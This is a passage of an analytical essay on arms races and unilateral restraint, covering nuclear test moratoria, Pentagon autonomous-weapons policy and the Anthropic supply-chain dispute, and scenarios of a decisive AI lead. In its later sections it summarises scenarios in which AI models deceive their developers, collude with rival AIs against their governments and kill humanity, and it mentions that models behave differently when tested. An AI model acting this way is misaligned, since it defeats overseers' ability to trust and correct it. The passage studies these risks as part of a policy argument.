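The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's testing halt and called it propaganda. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* objected that Gorbachev had stopped only after finishing his tests for 1985. A White House statement of December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) said the Soviets had ended the last moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. It also argued that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable and its deterrent credible. According to the Nuclear Museum, joining would have halted the development of SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme.

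The United States also complained about poor verification, but this was not its decisive objection. Time reported that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December, saying American inspectors would be welcome if the United States stopped testing too. The offer was vague, but it accepted inspection on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had again ruled out by the time of the 1963 treaty. In its statement two weeks later, the White House treated verification as separate from the moratorium and said the United States would have to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. A government that takes this position prefers both sides testing to neither testing, a deadlock that inspectors cannot resolve.

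On 8 December 1986, seven senior Soviet officials sent the Communist Party leadership a secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986). They valued the moratorium for its political effect abroad, but reported that the Americans had tested 23 times and that further abstention "might cause harm to our security". They recommended resuming only after the first American test of 1987, at about the old rate, and offering to stop again whenever Washington did. The memorandum supports the charge that Moscow wanted publicity, but it does not show that the offer was false, because the officials were prepared to return to a mutual halt. The United States began its next series of tests in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the same month.

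### Why one first step was answered

| Osgood's rule | 1958–1961 | Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Gorbachev's halt, 1985–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small at first | No, it covered all tests | Yes, atmospheric tests only | No, it covered all tests |
| 2. Varied | No | Partly, with the hotline | Little, mainly one step extended |
| 3. Hard to predict | No, Moscow had long called for a ban | Probably | At first, perhaps |
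| 4. Sincere | Doubtful on both sides by 1961 | Probably | Mixed with publicity |
| 5. Announced, with an invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Continued without an answer | No, each halt depended on the other | No, it depended on others not testing | Yes, for almost 17 months |
| 7. Retaliation safe | Yes | Yes | Yes, with growing doubts |

Gorbachev followed the sixth rule far better than Kennedy did and got nothing from Washington, so persistence cannot explain the difference in outcomes. The first rule explains it better, since the only step that led to a treaty was also the smallest. But the size of that step probably mattered because of what each government wanted. Kennedy offered to give up tests that both sides could do without and that each could monitor with its own instruments. In 1961 the Soviet government believed that it was behind and that testing would help it catch up, and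 in 1985 the American government wanted to continue testing whatever Moscow did.

The treaty was easy to accept because it restrained little. It ended atmospheric testing by its three original signatories, which benefited public health, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued.

Three episodes cannot establish a rule about when first steps work. They involve the same two rivals and the same technology, and they were not independent, since Reagan's officials cited the Soviet break of 1961 as a reason to refuse in 1985. The single success also has at least four plausible causes besides the pledge. The general claim that whichever side holds back first loses is easier to test, because one clear exception refutes it. Kennedy's pledge is such an exception, as the United States gave up atmospheric tests first and its defence secretary thought the resulting ban served American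 interests. Even in the two failures, the side that held back lost months of testing rather than its security. But in every case that side already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy its rival, so it could safely wait for an answer.

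## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's AI strategy

The argument for racing to build autonomous weapons concerns systems that armies are already buying. Soldiers defending a base against a swarm of drones may have twenty seconds to respond, whereas governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons could wait months to see whether a rival would follow. If the enemy's weapons choose their targets without waiting for a person, an army that insists on human approval may lose the fight before its officers have decided whether to fire.

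An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) distinguishes the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine from fully autonomous ones, which take people out of the decision entirely. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

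### How speed pushes people out of the decision

Suppose twelve drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and the defenders detect them a kilometre away, 20 seconds before they arrive. If an officer needs five seconds to check each target, the defenders stop four drones and eight get through. Software that needs half a second per target could stop all twelve in six seconds. Three officers working in parallel could also stop all twelve, but the attacker can send a hundred next time. Human review here can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage", as The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* puts it.

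The pressure can spread from one decision to the next. For example, two countries might both start by requiring a person to approve every shot.

1. A lets its air defences fire at incoming drones automatically, because its officers cannot keep up.
2. B's attacks now fail, so it sends larger swarms. Its operators cannot steer hundreds of drones at once, so they let the drones choose their own targets.
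3. A cannot stop them all and decides to destroy B's launchers before they fire. The launchers move every few minutes, so A lets software choose those targets too.
4. B is afraid of losing its launchers and programs them to fire at the first sign of an attack.

A's first move was purely defensive, and each later move answered the one before. In the end neither country is faster than the other, just as two railways to Seistan would have cancelled each other out. But both countries have removed the people who might have caught a mistake. If A's software misreads a civilian aircraft as an attack, the two countries could be exchanging fire before anyone in either government has decided to fight.

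Whether a country should give up human review depends partly on how often its machines make mistakes. Suppose a country loses 8 points if it is the slower side and gains 6 if it is the faster side, and that speed makes no difference if both sides keep review or both drop it. Dropping review also exposes the country to mistakes that a person would have caught. If one such mistake would lose it 100 points, a 5 per cent chance of making it is an average loss of 5 points.

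| Average cost of mistakes | Should we drop review if the rival keeps it? | Should we drop review if the rival drops it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes: 6 − 5 = 1, better than 0 | Yes: −5, better than −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | No: 6 − 7 = −1, worse than 0 | Yes: −7, better than −8 | Trust game |
| 10 | No: 6 − 10 = −4, worse than 0 | No: −10, worse than −8 | We keep review whatever the rival does |

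In every row, both sides would be better off if both kept human review. But a country that is the only one to keep it is worse off for doing so only if its machines are reliable enough for the first or second row. The disadvantage of being slower also varies. An army planning to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow loses almost nothing by having someone check the target, however good its software is.

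A commander can also approve attacks in advance, such as by letting the defences fire at anything that flies towards the base in the next ten minutes. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes human judgement moving in this way from the moment of action into design and policy. The commander is still responsible but can no longer reconsider a particular shot. Two armies could therefore both claim to keep weapons under human control and mean very different things by it.

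### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from Pete Hegseth. He predicted that AI would redefine military affairs within a decade, which is premise 1 of the racing argument. He called this change a race and, under the heading "Speed Wins", told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

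Hegseth did not estimate either risk. In the terms of the table, he assumed that delay does more harm than mistakes, and he applied this to everything the department does with AI. One of his seven priority projects is to develop software agents for office work. Another would use agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. The harm from a delay differs between these two projects, and so does the harm from a mistake.

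Hegseth's orders follow from that assumption. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. The orders list testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". They must also measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but Hegseth did not ask them to count failures separately.

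Much of this is defensible. Using year-old models is also risky, because older models tend to make more mistakes, and soldiers may find faults in the field that laboratory tests missed. Hegseth wanted their feedback within days and expected failures to speed up learning. That makes sense for a program that drafts reports, since someone can correct a bad draft, but it is much less convincing for a weapon whose first serious failure may kill the wrong people.

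In the same strategy, Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in adopting military AI. Six months earlier he had written that those adversaries had a "head start" in small drones, according to Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025). He wanted to go faster in both cases. A country may have good reasons to hurry whether it is ahead or behind, but then its position in the race does not justify the hurry. The racing argument also needs premise 2, that rivals would keep going if the United States slowed down. Hegseth's public text does not discuss this premise or mention agreements with rivals. The lack of diplomacy is unsurprising from a department that prepares for war, but Nicholson also left out agreements in 1903.

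### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He named the project to create it after Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger and more heavily armoured French army in 1415. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he reasoned that cheap, precise weapons in huge numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the military has long relied on.

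If he is right, premise 1 is true of these weapons, but premise 3, that a state that falls behind cannot catch up, becomes harder to believe. Weapons that are cheap to build are usually cheap to copy. Hegseth seems to have seen this. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said the lesson of Ukraine was that an army needs a system for adapting quickly, not that one type of drone wins wars. This leaves a more limited version of premise 3, in which an army that needs six months to answer a new drone can catch up in peacetime but may not have that long in a war.

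A Pentagon memo published on 3 December sets milestones for establishing the command by October 2027. The Pentagon plans to choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January, but support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can create the command without Congress, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army already ordered its own command the day after Hegseth's speech, and it wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and minefield-clearing machines in service by fiscal year 2028. Once officers' budgets and careers depend on these weapons, a later government will find it harder to give up the weapons, even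 if a rival offers to do the same.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Hegseth's January strategy also required that, within 180 days, every new AI contract permit "any lawful use." This worsened a dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude the military and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce these limits technically.

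In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, because AI can combine scattered records, many of them legal to buy, into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help improve them. Amodei and Hegseth both wanted the United States to stay ahead of its rivals. On weapons, they disagreed mainly about the consequences of mistakes and who should decide when a machine is ready.

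The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

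Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

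| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, it enforced its contract terms in good faith | Yes, it trains restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes, unlawfully | No |
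| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider ban | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

The California judge, Rita Lin, stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She doubted that it feared sabotage, because it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and had written, "we are very close here." The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted by ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation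 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

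Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A commander planning a mission needs to know that the software will do what it did in training, so the Pentagon's case does not depend on whether Anthropic would ever sabotage anything. The need for predictability is a good reason to prefer a supplier without conditions, but a weak reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in business unrelated to defence.

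### What one supplier's refusal costs its country

By 2 March OpenAI had published its own agreement with the department. It allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the models will run only in the cloud and not on devices that could become part of an autonomous weapon. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, dispute OpenAI's claim that the contract locks in today's law. If they are right, the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy.

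Anthropic's refusal by itself did the United States very little harm, because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. The Pentagon said that it did not want the two forbidden uses anyway, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude for everything else or to help the department move to another provider. The racing argument is about unilateral restraint by a country, and the United States did not hold back, so the refusal gave China no advantage.

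The ban probably hurt the military more than the refusal did. Hegseth had told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive fields. Officials would have had little reason to do so if the alternatives had been just as good. Hegseth chose to remove Claude rather than accept a contract with two exceptions, and any loss to the military from the removal resulted from that choice.

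If one company refuses to supply a model for a weapon and another agrees, the refusal does the country little harm, but it also does little to prevent the weapon. Anthropic's limits would constrain the United States only if every leading supplier adopted them. The Pentagon would then have to build its own models or do without, and the racing argument would apply in earnest. A company that wants to prevent unreliable weapons, rather than just avoid making them, therefore needs rules that also bind its competitors.

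### China's stated limits and its conduct

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper to the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva that urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. A Chinese defence spokesman repeated the call for human control in March 2026, when reporters asked him about the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

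The Chinese military is also eager to use AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describe integrating AI as key to the military's plans for "intelligentization". Yuan (2026) cites a 2022 article in the military's newspaper about a contest to seize the "commanding heights" of future war. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The newspaper's language is hard to reconcile with the plea not to seek absolute advantage, though a country that fears falling behind might use it too.

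All of this is compatible with China's other limit, because an army can use AI for intelligence, planning and targeting and still require a person to approve each attack. Articles about future war do not show whether any Chinese weapon in service fires without approval. The limit is also easy to keep as long as nobody defines it. American and Chinese experts have been writing a shared glossary but had not finished it by October 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that "meaningful human control" appeared among the Chinese terms but not the American ones. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both governments also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

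In September 2026 two members of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals for closing some of these gaps. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them:

- Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.
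- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that neither country should let AI decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems on its own.
- Jiang also wanted a shared definition of human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.
- He added a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

The hotline would come too late to stop the first exchange between automated systems. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A call could explain the mistake, but only if the other side answered. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after the United States had found a Chinese balloon over its territory. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until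 the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline could still help leaders who are deciding whether to retaliate. A rule that keeps people in charge of starting an attack would help sooner, because it slows the exchange itself.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed the proposals. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

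### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In November 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. On 21 November the members agreed to start drafting possible rules and finish by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

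Russia and the United States had raised similar objections in 2021, when the same treaty's members failed to agree. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what international law already required. Neither objection shows that a government prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, because a government in a trust game would also avoid committing itself if it doubted its rivals. But if the United States and Russia expect to be among the leaders in these weapons, the talks may be in deadlock.

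The consensus rule lets either of them block a treaty. Supporters could instead write one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel landmines, and hope to put pressure on the rest. One objection is that the countries that signed would give up weapons that the largest military powers kept. Ukraine would have more reason than most to object, since it is fighting Russia with partly autonomous weapons. Yet it was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine may have risked nothing by taking this position, since Russia was going to block the protocol anyway.

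### Human control of nuclear weapons

The objection's assumption that a country gives something up by obeying a limit is wrong in the last row of the table, because human review prevents mistakes that would do more harm than the delay. The clearest example is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A country that mistakenly launched against a nuclear power would probably face retaliation and could lose its own cities. If enough of its missiles and submarines would survive an attack, it loses little by letting a leader take time to decide. It should then keep a person in charge even if its rival does not, because automating its own launches would not protect it from the rival's mistakes.

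In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes. China had made no matching pledge. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspectors, and software would be hard to inspect anyway, but this matters less than premise 4 suggests because each country has its own reason to comply. It is unclear whether the American promise led to the Chinese one, but the United States gave up nothing it needed during the two years it held the position alone.

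This reasoning depends on weapons that can survive an attack. A government that expected to lose its whole arsenal within minutes might let a machine launch its weapons rather than risk being too late to retaliate. AI could increase that fear if it helped an enemy find submarines or mobile missiles. It could also reduce the fear, since Depp and Scharre (2024) think AI could improve early warning and make a country's ability to retaliate more resilient. A government that wants its rival to keep people in charge of launches therefore has a reason not to threaten the rival's last missiles.

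Critics argue in War on the Rocks that preventing an AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. A president may order a strike because software has reported an attack that is not happening, or because automation has left no time to check. The 2024 agreement covers the final decision to launch but leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that inform that decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both show signs of doing so. Like the treaty of 1963, the agreement was easy to reach partly because it restricted so little.

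CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment and let experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Warning systems would be a sensible place to start, because neither country gains if the other's software falsely reports an attack.

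## Written scenarios of a decisive AI lead

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no historical evidence of what happens to the country that comes second. The case for racing to build one rests largely on scenarios, which are written accounts of how the next few years might go. In the most dramatic scenarios, a lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. If such an advantage is attainable, premises 1 and 3 of the racing argument are both true in their strongest form. Three scenarios published between 2024 and 2026 describe how better software could make one state dominant and what would happen to mutual restraint along the way.

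### From better models to a dominant state

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI and starting an investment firm focused on AGI. He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 and to make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought the resulting superintelligence would design new weapons and speed up the industry needed to build them. He compared a lead of a year or two with the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and thought such a lead might be enough to overcome a nuclear arsenal. He argued that if the United States and its allies did not build superintelligence first, China would, and could make dictatorship permanent. He wanted the American government to take charge of the effort, guard its secrets and stay well ahead.

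Aschenbrenner considered mutual restraint, but thought that an arms control agreement would be unstable while the race was close, because either side could break out and win within months. He therefore wanted the agreement to come after an American victory. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe his plan, under which the United States would use part of its lead to make AI safe, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that the plan works only if China takes no action while it is losing, the United States can then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and an American government wants to use its lead for safety. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

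The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of its own research. Chinese spies steal one of the models, the American lead shrinks to months, and officials start to worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings, one for each choice.

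In the race ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Both countries use superintelligent AI to build robot factories and new weapons. Their AIs then negotiate a peace and design a joint successor to enforce it, but the peace is a trick, since neither AI serves its government. In 2030 the successor kills humanity, starting with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the suspect model, pools the computing power of American companies and builds a safer model while staying ahead. The American AI makes a deal with the Chinese AI, which betrays its own government, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

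*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast and doesn't recommend either ending. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium. *AI 2027* includes two agreements between the powers, a fake one and one that amounts to a Chinese defeat. The contest is still not zero-sum, because both countries lose everything in the race ending.

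The third scenario, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), supports the company's call for Washington to stop Chinese firms from smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres. The company also wanted penalties for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, and more promotion of American AI abroad. In the good ending, the United States has adopted these policies and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster, sells them cheaply around the world and breaks into other countries' critical infrastructure.

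Anthropic describes more modest steps from an AI lead to power than Aschenbrenner does. Better models find software flaws, speed up research on chips and other technologies, and can reach the armed forces within weeks. Nobody disarms China in either of Anthropic's endings. In the good one, the American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

In the bad ending, American models are a few months ahead. When Anthropic wrote it in May 2026, the company thought they were at least several months ahead, so it was describing something close to the existing gap as a defeat. Counting only a long lead as success makes the contest zero-sum by definition, because two countries cannot both be two years ahead.

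Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic recognises that the two countries have a common interest. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies and governments in both to skimp on safety, and it supports talks with Chinese experts. It thinks those talks will go best if the United States has a large lead. Neither ending has both countries holding back, though Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown four months later. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the policies it supports would hamper, which is a good reason to check its evidence.

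| Scenario | How a lead becomes power | Endings | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | New weapons, perhaps enough to overcome nuclear deterrence | America and its allies win, or China does | After an American victory |
| *AI 2027* | Automated research, then robot industry and weapons | AI kills humanity, or a few Americans hold power | A fake treaty, or a deal made from an American lead |
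| *2028* | Cyber operations, faster research, world markets | A lead of 12 to 24 months, or near parity | Safety talks, preferably from a large lead |

In all three scenarios, any real agreement with China depends on the United States getting ahead first. A Chinese official who believed them would have strong reason to prevent that lead and little reason to wait for the terms. The same objection applies to a freeze that leaves one side behind, but here the weaker side also has to watch the gap grow before it gets an offer.

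### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

However good American AI becomes, the United States cannot impose its will on China if China can still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore requires AI that can find and destroy those weapons, stop them in flight, or disable the systems that leaders use to order a launch.

Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who fear that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. These scenarios have some plausibility. Submarines and mobile launchers survive because they are hard to find, and AI is good at picking faint patterns out of a lot of data. A missile shield has to track many fast objects at once, which is also a computational problem. AI that is good at finding flaws in software might also find them in a rival's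 command network.

The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from what nuclear weapons changed. Before them, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. Now it does not, which is why North Korea, with about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion. An AI that made the United States ten times richer would not change this. It would have to remove the threat of retaliation, and a rival has many ways to preserve that threat:

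- **Against a search for its weapons,** it can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and bury spare warheads. If the oceans became transparent, submarines could hide in large lakes inside the country's own borders, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.
- **Against a missile shield,** it can use missiles that change course at random, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because American missile defence worried it. A desperate government could also smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.
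- **Against a break-in to its command systems,** it can disconnect them from outside networks and use code tables printed on paper. A successful break-in would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

An attacker must also succeed almost completely on the first attempt, and cannot rehearse it realistically. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but in practice one bug in the attacker's software might spare dozens. Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate the odds reliably, because thousands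 of steps would have to go right and no test data exist.

Someone who takes superintelligence seriously may find this list irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in the chain of command. But he points out that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with an AI powerful enough to make a lead decisive. This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible.

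A more practical difficulty is that countermeasures take years to build, and a fast-moving leader might strike before they were ready. But the leader would need more than better software. It would also have to build hardware such as ocean sensors and orbital interceptors, and as Fearon notes, factories, training and thousands of small decisions come between an idea and a working weapon. A rival would probably see much of this happening. The countermeasures would also carry dangers, since nobody can call back a missile that needs no contact after launch.

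Fearon's case against a decisive lead is strong when a country is a year or two ahead and still has to act through hardware, but much weaker if AI suddenly becomes able to manipulate people at will. He accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, and that a country could gain a large advantage in a conventional attack, at least in the short run, if it alone could disable its enemy's military networks. AI could therefore give its owner a large military advantage, as Premise 1 claims, without that advantage being decisive.

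In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI was about to neutralise their missiles, they might attack first, even if Fearon was right and they had nothing to fear.

### A race without a finishing line

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no equivalent of the American Moon landing, which in the popular account ended the space race. A country that builds a better system keeps its lead only until its rival builds one too, as happened with earlier weapons. To win permanently, it would have to use the lead while it lasted, by conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it ever after, or threatening it with annihilation. They think people who want to win the race should say openly that winning would require this.

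Anthropic's paper also says that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finishing line, and it expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". But it expects the leader's advantage to grow, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models help to build their successors. Some of the figures it cites fit this expectation. By one estimate, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

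The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 2 per cent. An AI that improves itself very quickly could therefore turn a short lead into a huge one, even if there is no point at which the race is won, although the rival would still reach each level six months later. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this. If they are wrong, the leader would have a brief period of great superiority. Whether it could achieve anything permanent in that time again depends on nuclear deterrence.

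### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a country may lose, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI.

The argument for racing already includes the danger of losing, and someone who fears losing may want to race faster. That danger is a reason not to race only if the rival is not yet racing and might start in response.

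War could start in several ways. AI systems are hard to count and assess, so each side might overestimate its chances. The side falling behind might strike while it still could. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would break out. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Politicians' scepticism may therefore keep the peace for a while, but it also makes them slower to notice the third danger.

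That danger is an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Trainers reward a model for what it does but largely cannot tell why it does it. Models can also often recognise a test, and they sometimes behave differently during one. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A race makes the problem worse because safety work takes time and a developer who skips it may finish first, a trade-off studied in formal models of races. If control fails, both sides lose, largely regardless of which country built the system, so the contest is not zero-sum in this respect.

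A government could accept the third danger and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think defeat by a rival is about as bad as extinction might run a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid defeat. The disagreement is then about how bad second place would be. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed country in second place could still defend its vital interests, that risk is very hard to justify.

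Rendall and colleagues recommend that a country that finds a way to keep AI under control share it with its rivals, a unilateral step that would put the country at little disadvantage. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share such a method. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a better method of control might also help a rival build more useful AI, so sharing it could disadvantage the first mover more than it first appears.

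### Whether China is racing

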